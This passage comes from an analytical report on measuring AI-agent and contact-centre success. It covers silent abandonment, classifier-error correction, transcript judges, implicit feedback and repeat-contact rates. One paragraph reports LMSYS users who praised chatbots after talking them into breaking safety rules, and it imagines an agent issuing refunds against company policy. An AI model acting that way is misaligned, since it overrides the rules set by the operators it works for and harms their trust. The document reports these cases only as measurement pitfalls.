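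If such a customer typed a question while waiting, the timestamps look the same as those of a customer who read the employee's answer and never replied, because both wrote something before the employee arrived and nothing afterwards. Castellanos and colleagues call these chats uncertain. As far as they know, every company counts them as served, which is the human-staffed equivalent of an assumed resolution.

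LivePerson supplied data from 17 Western companies, which handle between about 23,000 and more than 740,000 conversations a month. Uncertain conversations made up 3% to 70% of the total, with an average of 22%, while customers who openly left the queue accounted for 0.1% to 10.1%. The 70% is an upper limit on silent abandonment at that company, since some of those customers did get an answer.

*Silent Abandonment in Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and Goldberg, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also covered companies that do not let customers type while they wait. Silent abandonment is easier to identify there because an employee cannot have served a customer who never stated a problem. At these companies, it made up about two-thirds of all abandonment on average. It accounted for 3% to 59% of conversations, so ambiguous chats alone do not explain the wide range.

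For one American telecommunications company, the researchers also had the text of the uncertain chats. The company's log held 332,978 interactions from May 2017, and the researchers discarded 0.4% of them as faulty. Of the rest, 5.1% were customers who openly left the queue, 70.5% were customers who clearly received service, and 24.4% were uncertain. The researchers read a random sample of 650 uncertain chats and judged that 308 customers had left before the employee arrived and 342 had been served.

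They then trained a classifier on these labels to sort the roughly 80,000 uncertain chats. Its inputs include a few telling words from each side, the customer's time in the queue and the amount the employee wrote. The researchers counted a chat as abandoned if the classifier scored it above 0.47. On 138 test chats, this cut-off gave the best combination of sensitivity (the share of abandoned chats classified as abandoned, 85%) and specificity (the share of served chats classified as served, 76%).

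The classifier marked 51.8% of the uncertain chats as abandoned, which is 12.6% of all conversations. Adding the 5.1% in which people left openly raises the estimated abandonment rate to 17.7%, more than three times what the company had counted. The people who gave up had waited 15.9 minutes on average, not 7.3 as the company believed.

The study estimates that 15.3% of capacity is lost to absent customers, or $5,457 per employee a year. Most of that is time when abandoned chats stayed open, up to the company's two-hour timeout. An open chat costs money only if it takes a slot that another customer needs. Messages to absent customers made up only 3.2% of what employees wrote.

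The label "served" can also overstate success, because it means only that the employee answered. Nobody asked the customers whether the answer worked or whether they saw it. Employees sent customers in this group an average of 4.3 messages without getting a reply. Some of those customers had presumably stopped looking at the chat, so even a perfect classifier of this kind would leave the true success rate unknown.

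### Correcting a count for the classifier's mistakes

The classifier was wrong about one in five test chats. These errors do not generally cancel out, but an analyst who knows how often they happen can correct the total.

Take agent A from the example of 1,000 conversations, where 300 users confirmed success and 500 left silently. Suppose a classifier marks 340 of the 500 silent endings as solved. Adding these to the 300 gives a true success rate of 64%. But suppose tests have shown that the classifier recognises only 90% of solved endings (sensitivity 0.9) and only 60% of unsolved ones (specificity 0.6). It then wrongly marks the other 40% of unsolved endings as solved. If *x* of the 500 were really solved, we expect

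340 = 0.9*x* + 0.4 × (500 − *x*)

The right-hand side simplifies to 200 + 0.5*x*, so *x* is 280. True success is (300 + 280) / 1,000, or 58%.

In general, if the classifier marks a share *m* of cases as belonging to a class, then

true share = (*m* − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.68 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.56, and 56% of 500 is 280. Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

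The correction depends on the classifier's error rates, and the division magnifies any mistake in them. If the specificity were 0.5, the same 340 marks would imply 225 solved endings and a true success rate of 52.5%; if it were 0.7, they would imply 317 and about 62%. The error rates must also be measured on silent leavers whose outcome is known, because a classifier tested on users who typed "thanks" may do much worse on users who typed nothing.

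Castellanos and colleagues did not apply this correction to their telecom figures, but their published error rates are enough to calculate it. The class of interest is now abandonment, so the corrected share is (0.518 − 0.24) / (0.85 + 0.76 − 1), or about 46% instead of 51.8%. Total abandonment would then be about 16%, not 17.7%.

The researchers drew the hand-labelled sample at random, and its rate of 47.4% (308 of 650 chats), with a margin of about four points either way, agrees well with the corrected figure. Reading those 650 chats was therefore enough to estimate the company's total without a classifier. A classifier is more useful for finding which customers left, or for tracking the rate from week to week without reading hundreds of chats each time.

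The classifier's error rates are somewhat uncertain. It was right on 80% of the 138 test chats but on 91% of another 100 chats that the researchers had set aside. If sensitivity and specificity were both 91%, the corrected share would be 52%, and the correction would hardly matter. The 47% from the random sample does not depend on either accuracy figure, so it is probably the best estimate available. Any mistakes the researchers made when reading the chats would affect both this estimate and the corrected one.

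### Estimating patience when the outcome and the leaving time are both uncertain

To decide how many staff to employ, companies also want to know how long customers will wait before giving up. If a customer openly closes the window after 7 minutes, their patience was 7 minutes. If a customer is served after 10 minutes, their patience was at least 10 minutes (right-censored). If an employee becomes free after 20 minutes and the customer has already left silently, their patience was less than 20 minutes (left-censored). When we cannot tell whether a customer was served or left silently, we do not know whether the waiting time is a lower or an upper limit on their patience.

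Castellanos and colleagues tackled this with an expectation-maximization algorithm, a standard technique that alternates between guessing missing labels and re-estimating a model from the guesses. Their model assumes that patience follows an exponential distribution with rate θ, so that average patience is 1/θ. The time until an employee becomes free follows another exponential distribution, with rate γ. A customer who gives up closes the chat with probability *q* and otherwise leaves silently. The model treats all customers as alike, and assumes that the wait the system imposes is unrelated either to patience or to whether a departing customer closes the chat. If the log shows a time *u*, the three kinds of record then have these likelihoods:

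served: e^(−θ*u*) × γe^(−γ*u*)

left openly: *q* × θe^(−θ*u*) × e^(−γ*u*)

left silently: (1 − *q*) × (1 − e^(−θ*u*)) × γe^(−γ*u*)

In the first line, e^(−θ*u*) is the chance that patience lasts longer than *u*. In the third, 1 − e^(−θ*u*) is the chance that it runs out sooner. The algorithm works as follows.

1. It gives each uncertain chat a random starting probability of being a silent departure, and calculates first estimates of θ, *q* and γ from these.
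2. In the expectation step, it replaces the probability for each uncertain chat with 1 − e^(−θ*u*), using the latest θ. If average patience is 81 minutes, a customer whose turn came after 10 minutes has a 12% chance of having left, and one whose turn came after an hour has a 52% chance.
3. In the maximization step, it counts each uncertain chat as partly a silent departure and partly a served customer, in those proportions. It then finds the θ, *q* and γ that make the whole log most likely.
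4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

For the telecom company, the algorithm estimated average patience at 81.1 minutes. That is long, but the company's automatic message told customers to get on with their day while they waited. Among simpler methods, counting all uncertain customers as served gave 166 minutes with the usual call-centre method, and counting them all as open departures gave 28. As a benchmark, the researchers used a sample of 2,500 conversations that included the 650 labelled by hand, and got 81.9 minutes. They concluded that only the algorithm handled the missing labels properly.

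There is a problem with this conclusion. Under the published formulas, the uncertain chats have no effect on the final estimate of patience. Once the algorithm has settled, the "served" part of each uncertain chat pushes the estimate up and the "silent departure" part pushes it down by exactly the same amount. What remains is

average patience = total waiting time in the other chats / number of open departures

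The study's averages confirm this. Clearly served customers waited 5.3 minutes and those who left openly waited 7.3, so the formula gives (70.5 × 5.3 + 5.1 × 7.3) / 5.1, or 80.6 minutes. That matches the algorithm's 81.1 to within rounding. Deleting every uncertain chat from the log and applying the usual call-centre method would have given the same answer. The estimate may still be about right, as the benchmark suggests, but its accuracy cannot come from anything the algorithm learned about silent leavers.

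The cause seems to lie in step 2. A customer in an uncertain chat has gone silent as well as waited, and the formula doesn't account for silence being much more common among people who gave up. By the classifier's count, 71% of customers who abandoned the queue did so silently, while only about 14% of served customers never wrote to the employee. For a 17-minute wait, the average for uncertain chats, the published formula gives a 19% chance that the customer had left. Including those two shares raises the chance to about 54%, much closer to the 47% that the researchers found by reading. The algorithm's probabilities are therefore unsuitable for counting silent leavers, and Castellanos and colleagues used their classifier for that.

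In an extended version of the algorithm that compares groups of customers, those who typed more than one word while waiting appeared 2.86 times as patient as those who did not. The uncertain chats drop out of this comparison too. The researchers present the result as a correlation that a randomized experiment should test.

### Chats that the software closed too early

Some users who look like silent leavers are just slow to reply, and the software closes the chat before they do. Timeouts range from 2 minutes to 2 hours across companies, according to *Closing the Service* (Castellanos, Daw and colleagues, 2024), which simulated several closing rules. A longer timeout reduces the risk of cutting off customers in the middle of a problem but can't eliminate it, and it keeps staff tied to empty chats.

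In *What You Say Versus When You Say It* (January 2026), Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov tried to measure how often this happens. They used 70,662 chats from late 2021 between customers of an American food-delivery company and its human staff, who could use replies suggested by AI. This count excludes chats in which the customer left the queue before reaching anyone. The software closed 27.3% of the chats automatically.

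The log had no customer identifiers, so the researchers could not look up who came back. Instead, they searched for chats that opened with a complaint about an earlier chat, for example that it had "timed out", and found 436. They then looked through the hour before each one for the chat the customer meant, matching details such as the item or the location by hand, and got three labels.

| Label | What the researchers required | Chats |
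|---|---|---|
| Successful closure | The customer gave thanks or declined further help, with no known complaint within an hour | 5,145 |
| Premature closure | The customer came back within an hour to complain, and the researchers matched the two chats | 96 |
| Uncertain | Everything else | 65,421 |

The uncertain group is 92.6% of the total. (The study gives 86%, which does not fit its own counts.)

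To estimate a rate from 96 known cases, the researchers used positive-unlabelled learning, which infers how common a class is from some known members and many cases of unknown class. Suppose the software closed 200 of 1,000 chats too early, and each of the 200 had a one-in-ten chance of being labelled. About 20 would be labelled, and dividing 20 by 0.1 gives 200, but in practice nobody knows the chance of being labelled.

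A classifier can estimate it. The analyst trains the classifier to predict whether a chat carries the label. If every premature closure is equally likely to have been labelled, then

chance of a label = 0.1 × chance of premature closure

for any chat, given its features. A chat that was unmistakably closed too early should therefore score 0.1. The analyst takes the average score of labelled chats that the classifier did not see in training, and uses that as the estimate of the unknown 0.1.

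For the food-delivery company, this average was about 0.007, so the researchers had found fewer than one in a hundred of the premature closures. They divided each unlabelled chat's score by this number, averaged the results and concluded that the software had closed 19% of chats too early. The standard error is 5.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%.

The 19% is a share of all chats in the data, not just those the software closed. That is roughly 13,400 chats, and the software closed only about 19,300. If the estimate is right, about 70% of the automatic closures were premature. That rate is possible, but it is high enough to justify checking the method's assumptions.

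One assumption behind the estimate is that the 96 labelled cases are a random draw from all premature closures, which is almost certainly false. A case was labelled only if the customer came back within the hour, complained about being cut off and mentioned something specific enough to match. Customers who gave up and ordered dinner elsewhere, or who phoned instead, were never labelled. If the chats of people who give up differ from those of people who come back and complain, the estimate will be either too high or too low.

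The calculation also assumes that the classifier can separate premature closures from other chats. Suppose that in the invented example, half of the chats that look like the labelled ones had ended properly. The labelled chats would then score 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the estimate would double from 200 to 400. If the classifier couldn't separate the two kinds of chat at all, it would give every chat the same score, and the estimate would rise to all 1,000. So even if the 96 cases were a random draw, overlap between the two kinds of chat would tend to make 19% an overestimate. The only figure that avoids both assumptions is the 0.6% minimum implied by the 436 complaints.

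A chat can also close prematurely after the customer's main problem is solved. For example, the customer may already have received a refund and been about to ask something minor.

### Message timing compared with text

Castellanos and colleagues also tested which clues show that a chat is over. Timing is the easiest clue to use, and they modelled it with a Hawkes process, in which each message raises the expected rate of further messages by a fixed amount and the rate then decays until the next message. If the current rate is λ and it decays at speed β, the chance that no more messages will come is e^(−λ/β).

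They compared this with neural networks that used message timing and features such as word counts, and with three language models given the text of the chat. They trained one of these, DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, on their own labelled chats. For the other two, Phi-3 and Llama 3, they only wrote a prompt asking whether the chat would continue.

Timing predicted whether another message would arrive within 60 seconds about as well as text did. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a moment when the chat continues above one when it does not, so guessing scores 0.5. The best Hawkes models scored 0.64 and DistilBERT scored 0.66 on a test sample of uncertain chats. Phi-3 and Llama 3 did worse than guessing, at about 0.4. That is weak evidence about current models, since both date from 2024 and the researchers chose models they could run locally to protect customers' privacy.

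Text was much better than timing for judging whether the service was really over. After the last message of a prematurely closed chat, DistilBERT assigned close to 90% probability to the right answer. The Hawkes model does worse here because every message, even "thanks, bye", raises its forecast of more messages. With the values fitted to the food-delivery data, its estimate of the chance that a chat is over cannot exceed 54% immediately after a message. The estimate then rises as the silence continues, in the same way for a satisfied customer as for one the software has cut off, so timing can help show that a user has gone but is poor evidence of why.

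The test favoured the text model, however. The researchers had selected the successful chats because the customer gave thanks or declined further help, so the model could do well just by learning those phrases. It is unknown how well DistilBERT can judge whether the service was over in the uncertain chats, which lack such phrases. Each training round also used only 77 chats of each kind, with 19 of each kind held back for testing.

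Combining the two approaches worked best on the successful chats. The Hawkes model tracked each chat, and DistilBERT ran only when the forecast of further messages dropped below a set level. At the best setting, DistilBERT ran 3.6 times per chat, compared with 12.6 when it ran after every message, and the combination was slightly more accurate. An operator would mainly use this to set a better rule for closing chats, so that fewer people become silent leavers by accident.

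### Call lengths in automated phone menus

Automated phone menus had the same problem long before AI agents did, since many callers press a few keys and hang up. These menus resemble AI agents more closely than queues for human staff do, because the machine itself is supposed to provide the service.

Carmeli (2014) studied about 45 million calls to a medium-sized bank's phone menu from May 2008 to June 2009. In 61.6% of them, the caller never asked to speak to staff. A bank that treated containment as success could have reported a 61.6% success rate, even though one call in ten went no further than identifying the caller.

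Carmeli estimated how often individual services in the menu succeeded by looking at how long callers stayed in them. Someone who leaves after three seconds, for example, cannot have heard a list of recent account activity. The recorded durations included both these quick exits and genuine uses, so Carmeli separated them with a mixture model, which represents the overall pattern as a sum of several simpler distributions and estimates the size of each.

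For recent account activity, the model used six distributions. The two shortest averaged about 2 and 4 seconds and together made up 13.4% of uses. The remaining 86.6% matches the 87% success rate that Carmeli gave for the service. Successful uses lasted 45 seconds on average. Across eight services, success rates ranged from 60% for transfers between accounts to 91.5% for credit card vouchers.

A later working paper by Carmeli and two co-authors (2019) used the same approach to estimate that 17% of customers abandoned the menu, according to Castellanos and colleagues. Their earlier version describes the 17% as customers whose self-service was unsuccessful. Either way, the figure is probably too low as an estimate of unsolved problems, because it counts anyone who listened long enough as successful, even a caller who heard the whole list and did not find the missing payment.

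In a phone menu, call length is a clue to whether the caller was served, because the recording plays at a fixed speed and a successful call therefore has a minimum length. But an AI agent in a chat window usually delivers its whole answer within seconds, and bad advice takes about as long to read as good advice.

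## Judging success from transcripts and users' next actions

Timing is weak evidence of whether an AI agent's answer was good, but operators can also use the transcript. A person or, increasingly, a language model reads the agent's answer and whatever the user wrote next, then decides whether the agent solved the problem. When a user leaves without replying, the judge has to decide from the answer alone.

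### How a language model labels a transcript

The operator gives a model the transcript and a prompt describing what counts as success, then asks it to judge whether the agent succeeded. A person can follow the same instructions, but more slowly. The prompt's wording matters a great deal because a judge told to look for satisfied users will pass different conversations from one told to look for solved problems.

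Galileo, which sells software for testing AI systems, publishes one such prompt, called *Conversation quality*. The judge reads a whole session and labels it GOOD or BAD according to the user's satisfaction, tone, engagement and overall experience. The first criterion listed for a good conversation is that the user does not express a certain thing, so a user who leaves without a word meets it automatically. Clients can also combine several verdicts into a score, which is 80% if four out of five are positive. The score measures how far the verdicts agree, not the probability that the user got what they came for.

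Galileo says this metric measures the flow of the conversation rather than task success. It also ignores anything the agent does without text, such as clicking a button. A courteous session in which the agent never issued a requested refund could therefore score well, so an operator would be wrong to report the score as a resolution rate.

Even a judge prompted directly to decide whether the agent resolved the request, as in Zendesk's check, may lack the facts to tell.

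### Plausible answers and solved problems

Suppose a customer asks about a missing refund. The agent replies that it has just sent $40, which should arrive within five days, and the customer leaves. A judge reading the transcript can see that the reply is on topic and promises what the customer wanted. If the judge also has the company's refund policy, it can check whether the policy allows that promise. But it would need the payment system's records to check whether the agent sent the money, and the customer's bank statement to check whether the money arrived.

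Operators can close part of this gap by also giving the judge a record of the agent's actions, which would expose, for example, a refund that the agent promised but never issued. This works best for tasks the agent carries out itself. It doesn't help much with advice, because the customer acts on it later and somewhere else. A customer who reads eight troubleshooting steps and gives up leaves the same transcript as one who follows them all and fixes the problem.

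So, as with Zendesk's check, a verdict of "not solved" usually deserves more trust than a verdict of "solved".

### Errors that judges miss without the user's complaint

Judges can also miss errors that are in the text. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this by planting errors in answers that OpenAI's o3 model gave to 500 difficult questions, on subjects such as software and mathematics. A second model spoiled each answer in four ways, producing 2,000 spoiled answers. In one, a command that deletes inactive accounts was changed to delete every account. The second model also wrote a simulated user complaint about each error.

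Next, an "improver" model revised every spoiled answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. The researchers used a large improver (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B). Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the correct fix, then checked which revisions had repaired the error. In a separate final comparison, it saw only the question and the two revisions, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

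The researchers repeated the procedure on 1,000 answers from real conversations, using complaints that users had typed. They kept only complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question, so they excluded a complaint if, for example, the user had asked for a pasta recipe and only later mentioned being vegan.

| | Fixed with the complaint | Fixed without it | Judge picks the repaired answer when only the complaint led to a repair |
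|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large improver | 95.6% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, small improver | 77.9% | 42.7% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, large improver | 89% | 70% | 34% |
| Real complaints, small improver | 53% | 26% | 54% |

The complaints clearly helped. The last column is worrying for anyone who relies on transcript judges. It covers cases where one answer had fixed the problem and the other had not. With the large improver, the judge chose correctly only about half the time on planted errors. On real complaints it was right 34% of the time, roughly what guessing among three verdicts would give.

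These figures are not general error rates for judges. The last column covers only errors that the improver could not fix unaided, so it selects for errors that are hard to see. Choosing between two answers is also a different task from deciding whether one answer solved a problem.

The results on real conversations are less reliable than those on planted errors, because it was harder to establish which answers had fixed the problem. The researchers measured agreement between the informed judge and humans with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors and only 0.24 for real conversations.

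Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that models struggle to recognise a good fix for an error they could not fix themselves. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small improver's revisions. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had repaired the error unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the complaint to do so. Some of that gap may arise because the second group of questions was harder. Still, an operator whose judge and agent run on the same model has reason to worry that the judge will approve the kinds of mistakes the agent makes.

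An earlier study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), found a similar result in real chats. It took conversations in which a user had objected to an answer and the chatbot had tried again, and used a reward model, trained to score answers roughly as people would, to compare the two attempts. The model preferred the second attempt in 58% of cases when the objection was included in its input, but in only 25% when it was left out. (A second attempt sometimes contains just the corrected part, which would look poor as an answer to the original question.) Both comparisons used the same pairs of answers, so the verdict depended heavily on the objection, which a judge doesn't have when a dissatisfied user leaves silently.

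### What the users who reply are like

Researchers call such reactions implicit feedback, meaning signs of approval or disapproval that people give without being asked for a rating. An operator might hope to learn how often the agent fails by counting these reactions. Liu and colleagues show how common they are in two public collections of chats. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat comes from people who shared their conversations in return for free access to OpenAI's GPT models.

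The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled each user message after the first as positive feedback, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, or asking for something missing. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations, and their kappa was 0.74 for the three-way split into positive, negative and no feedback.

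Feedback was very common among people who kept writing. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained some, and in WildChat 30 of 34 did. From the fifth message onwards, 24 of 25 messages in LMSYS and 85 of 86 in WildChat contained feedback. Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

This does not show that most users were unhappy, because the later messages come disproportionately from people whose problem was still unsolved. Someone who got a good answer the first time had no need to send a fifth message. This is informative dropout again, and here it makes the chatbot look worse than it was. The labels are also strict. Asking the chatbot to label the vertical axis of a chart counts as negative feedback, although many people would see that as an ordinary next step in a job that was going well.

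Praise can also be a misleading sign of success. In LMSYS, requests that led to positive feedback scored lower on a standard measure of quality than randomly chosen ones. Many users were trying to talk the chatbot into breaking its safety rules and praised it when it complied. Customers might similarly praise an agent that gives them refunds against company policy.

Automatic detection of feedback worked badly in this study. GPT-4o-mini, given whole conversations, found only 36% of the messages the researchers had labelled as feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. It was a small, cheap model even then, so newer models may well do better.

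Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether feedback could train better models. Using the content of users' complaints helped on a test of short questions but not on a test of longer, more complicated ones, and they concluded that feedback is a noisy training signal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the signal is good but biased judges hide its value. Their experiment with planted errors supports this, at least where a complaint identifies a real mistake. But the experiment gave every answer with a planted error a complaint, whereas real users decide whether to complain. The number of complaints can therefore be a poor guide to how many conversations failed, even when each complaint is excellent evidence about its own conversation.

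### How the ChatGPT study rated interactions

The largest published attempt to judge satisfaction from users' next messages is OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which classified a sample of conversations by topic, purpose and apparent quality. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the total as 1.5 million conversations. The main sample was drawn at random from messages sent on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025.

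To assess quality, a language model labeled each interaction good, bad or unknown by looking for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones by the middle of 2025. The ratio of good to bad was highest for conversations about self-expression, at seven to one, and lowest for multimedia and technical help, at about two to one.

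Liu and colleagues' result looks like the opposite, possibly because the two studies counted different things. Liu and colleagues treated any request for a repair or an addition as negative, while the ChatGPT classifier labelled signs of how the user felt. The chats in Liu and colleagues' study also came from different users and largely from older models. A ratio of good to bad follow-ups therefore means little without the labelling instructions.

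The ratio also leaves out users who sent no follow-up and those whose follow-up didn't show whether they were satisfied. If nine answers in ten were unknown, for example, a four-to-one ratio would fit any share of satisfied users from 8% to 98%. Labeling these cases "unknown" is more honest than assuming they were resolved, but the headline ratio doesn't show how many there are.

Comparisons between topics have the same problem. Suppose ChatGPT satisfies 80% of users in both self-expression and technical help, but users react differently in the two topics.

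| | Self-expression | Technical help |
|---|---|---|
| Users satisfied | 80% | 80% |
| Satisfied users who say so | 35% | 10% |
| Dissatisfied users who say so | 20% | 20% |
| Good follow-ups, as a share of all users | 28% | 8% |
| Bad follow-ups, as a share of all users | 4% | 4% |
| Ratio of good to bad | 7 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The ratios match the published ones, even with no difference in how well ChatGPT served the two groups. The pattern is also plausible, since people are likely to answer warmly in a personal conversation but go back to work once their code runs. Real differences in quality probably explain part of the gap, but we can't tell how much from the ratios.

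David Deming, one of the study's authors, explained in a blog post, *chatgpt really does offer mundane*, that GPT-5 classified each message and could use the previous ten as context. Chatterji and colleagues validated each classification prompt against human judgements of messages from WildChat. They could not read a sample of their own data because they had designed the system so that no human would see users' messages, which protects privacy. But WildChat's users had agreed to share their chats, and they may write differently from ChatGPT's ordinary users.

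The check on interaction quality went badly. A critique on the blog Thoughtful Technologist, *How People Use ChatGPT*, points out that the validation used only 149 conversations and that agreement among the human readers was low, with a kappa of 0.46 for a conversation's topic and 0.13 for its quality. If two readers each labeled 80% of conversations good, they would agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.13 would mean they actually agreed on about 72%. If people cannot agree on which users were satisfied, there are no reliable labels to test a model against.

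Messages asking for information or advice got higher ratings than others from both the classifier and direct user feedback, according to a passage from the study quoted by National Review. This agreement gives the finding some independent support, but both measures depend on users who chose to react, so they could share the same bias.

Users may write "thanks" before trying an agent's advice, so even a perfect reading of their next message would not show whether the advice worked.

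### Good abandonment

Search engine companies faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. They generally counted a search as successful if the user clicked a result and as a failure otherwise. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) showed that a search can succeed without a click, as when someone reads tomorrow's weather on the results page and leaves. They called this good abandonment and estimated from samples of abandoned searches that it could explain a substantial share of them, especially on phones. Williams and colleagues (2016) later tried to separate good from bad abandonment on phones using reading times and touch gestures, which can be recorded even when nobody clicks.

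An AI agent is supposed to give the user the whole answer, so good abandonment, where users leave because they have what they need, is the normal case. An operator that counted every silent leaver as a failure would repeat search engines' old mistake, and the error would be larger for agents. Assumed resolution is the opposite mistake because it counts silent leavers as successes.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a way to avoid both. In their example, where the reaction is copying an answer, they treat a copy as a sign of satisfaction and an answer that nobody copied as unlabelled rather than bad. The positive-unlabelled method in the food-delivery study assumed that every positive case was equally likely to be labelled. Wang and colleagues drop that assumption because people often copy a useful fact but rarely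 copy small talk, even when they enjoy it.

Write *p* for the chance that a user is satisfied with a given answer, and *t* for the chance that the user is in a position to react. A copy happens only if both are true, so its probability is *p* × *t*. If there is no copy, then

chance that the user was satisfied = *p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *p* × *t*)

Suppose two kinds of answer each satisfy 80% of users. If satisfied users copy a factual answer nine times out of ten, the formula gives a 0.08 / 0.28, or 29%, chance that a user who didn't copy it was satisfied, so the lack of a copy is a bad sign. If they copy small talk only one time in twenty, the chance is 0.76 / 0.96, or 79%, so the lack of a copy barely changes the estimate. Similarly, when a user doesn't thank an agent, that is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction if that kind of user normally does.

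The method trains one model to estimate *p* and another to estimate *t*, alternating between guessing the missing labels and updating the models, much like the algorithm for estimating patience in chat queues. In tests on three sets of rated answers, it explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% for treating every uncopied answer as bad. This gain was largest when few satisfied users reacted, as is the case for most agents. The method beat the best rival by only three to five points.

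However, Wang and colleagues simulated who would react to answers that people had rated explicitly, and did not observe any real copying. They set each chance of reacting partly by the true rating, which may have made the ratings easier to recover than they would be from a real log.

A more basic problem is that a log shows only how often people copy a certain kind of answer, which is *p* × *t*. A copying rate of 8% could mean that 80% of users were satisfied and 10% of those copied the answer, or that 10% were satisfied and 80% of those copied it. The published formulas treat *p* and *t* identically, so swapping the two models would fit the log equally well. The paper's proof that its method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities already equal the true ones. To tell which case is true, an operator needs outside information, such as how often satisfied users of that kind react.

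The method also treats every copy as a sign of satisfaction. Wang and colleagues mention accidental clicks as an exception. In customer service, a customer may also copy an agent's answer to paste it into a complaint.

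## Repeat contacts and other later signs of failure

An unsolved problem continues after the user leaves and the transcript ends. A customer whose refund never arrives may write again, phone, or send an angry email. These later contacts can expose failures that no reader of the original conversation could have spotted.

A repeat contact is a new contact by the same user about the same problem within a stated period. To count repeat contacts, an operator has to decide how to recognise the same user, what counts as the same problem, which channels to search and how long the period should be.

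### One set of customers, five rates

Suppose an agent has 1,000 conversations, and after 300 of them the customer gets in touch again within a week. Each row of the table adds one more restriction.

| What the operator counts | Returns | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any new contact within seven days | 300 | 30% |
| Only contacts about the same problem | 180 | 18% |
| Of those, only contacts through the chat window | 110 | 11% |
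| Of those, only contacts from the same device | 80 | 8% |
| Of those, only contacts within 24 hours | 40 | 4% |

Nothing about the agent or its customers differs between the 30% and the 4%.

Websites often recognise returning visitors by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. Someone who chats on a phone at lunch and tries again on a laptop that evening then looks like two people. An account number works better. It can also link a chat to a later phone call or email, provided that the customer logged in and the phone staff record the number. (Shared accounts cause the opposite error, since a couple with two separate questions can look like one person coming back.)

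Counting repeat contacts without phone and email makes a chat agent in particular look better than it is, because people it has failed have a good reason to try another channel. Intercom's deduction for returns, for example, applies only if the customer comes back to the same conversation.

Counting by conversation can even record a returning customer as an extra success. In the support system that Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, a session counts as automated if it is waiting for the customer and times out without a reply. Anything the customer writes later starts a new session. Someone who goes silent, comes back the next day and goes silent again could therefore add two automated sessions to the total. Borovkov and colleagues also had operators grade the correctness of resolutions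 blind, and found no significant difference from the existing service.

Matching two contacts by problem is harder than matching them by customer. An operator that ignores the subject will count a satisfied customer's new question as a failure. Broad labels such as "delivery" reduce this error but don't eliminate it, because the second contact may be about a different parcel. Narrow labels miss real repeat contacts when the chat agent and the phone staff describe the same problem in different words.

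The right window for counting repeat contacts depends on what the agent told people. If it promised a refund within five days, customers have no reason to complain on day two, and a 24-hour window will miss nearly all the refunds that never came. A window of several months would catch them, but it would also count more new problems that resemble the old one.

### Waiting until the window has passed

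A conversation that ended yesterday cannot yet have a five-day return. If the operator scores it anyway, it counts as a success by default.

If 20% of an agent's customers return within one day, 30% within two and 40% within five, an operator who scores conversations too early will underestimate the return rate. For three equal batches of conversations that are exactly one, two and five days old, the average so far would be 30%. Four days later, the average for the same conversations would be 40%. This underestimate matters most after an update to the agent, because the new version's customers have had the least time to come back.

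The simplest remedy is to leave out every conversation whose window is still open. An operator who does not want to wait can instead plot the share of customers who have returned against the time since their conversation, and let each conversation contribute only for as long as it has been under observation. In the example, all three batches show that 20% return on the first day. The two older batches show that, of the 80% who remain, one in eight returns on the second day. Only the oldest covers days three to five, when one in seven of the remaining 70% returns. The five-day rate is then

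1 − 0.8 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 40%

which is correct, although two-thirds of the conversations are less than five days old. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which is safe here because the censoring is purely administrative. The curve also helps with choosing a window, since a curve that is still climbing steeply on day five means that many returns are still to come.

### The T-Tech test

Few companies publish repeat-contact rates for an AI agent, and fewer still have a randomized comparison. The technology company T-Tech has published both. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to answer questions about a bank's referral programme, such as why the bonus for inviting a friend has not arrived. The agent can look up the programme's rules and the customer's records but cannot change anything. For eight days, T-Tech randomly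 assigned customers to this agent or to an older bot that followed scripted paths.

| | Older bot | New agent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 17,552 | 17,745 | |
| Closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% | +17.5 |
| Customer asked for a human | 11.8% | 11.7% | −0.1 |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% | −3.7 |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% | −5.2 |
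| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% | −2.9 |

Stoianov and colleagues write that closure does not necessarily mean resolution, so they monitor repeat contact separately.

The results are encouraging for the new agent. If most of the extra closures had come from people giving up, and most of those people had tried again, repeat contacts should have risen, but they fell. Requests for a human hardly changed, so the gain seems to come mainly from conversations that the old bot would have handed to a human without being asked. Expert reviewers, who did not know which system they were reading, also found at least one error in 9.3% of the new agent's interactions and 25.9% of the old bot's. Stoianov and colleagues give no confidence intervals for repeat contact, but with this many conversations in each arm, chance cannot plausibly explain gaps of three to five points.

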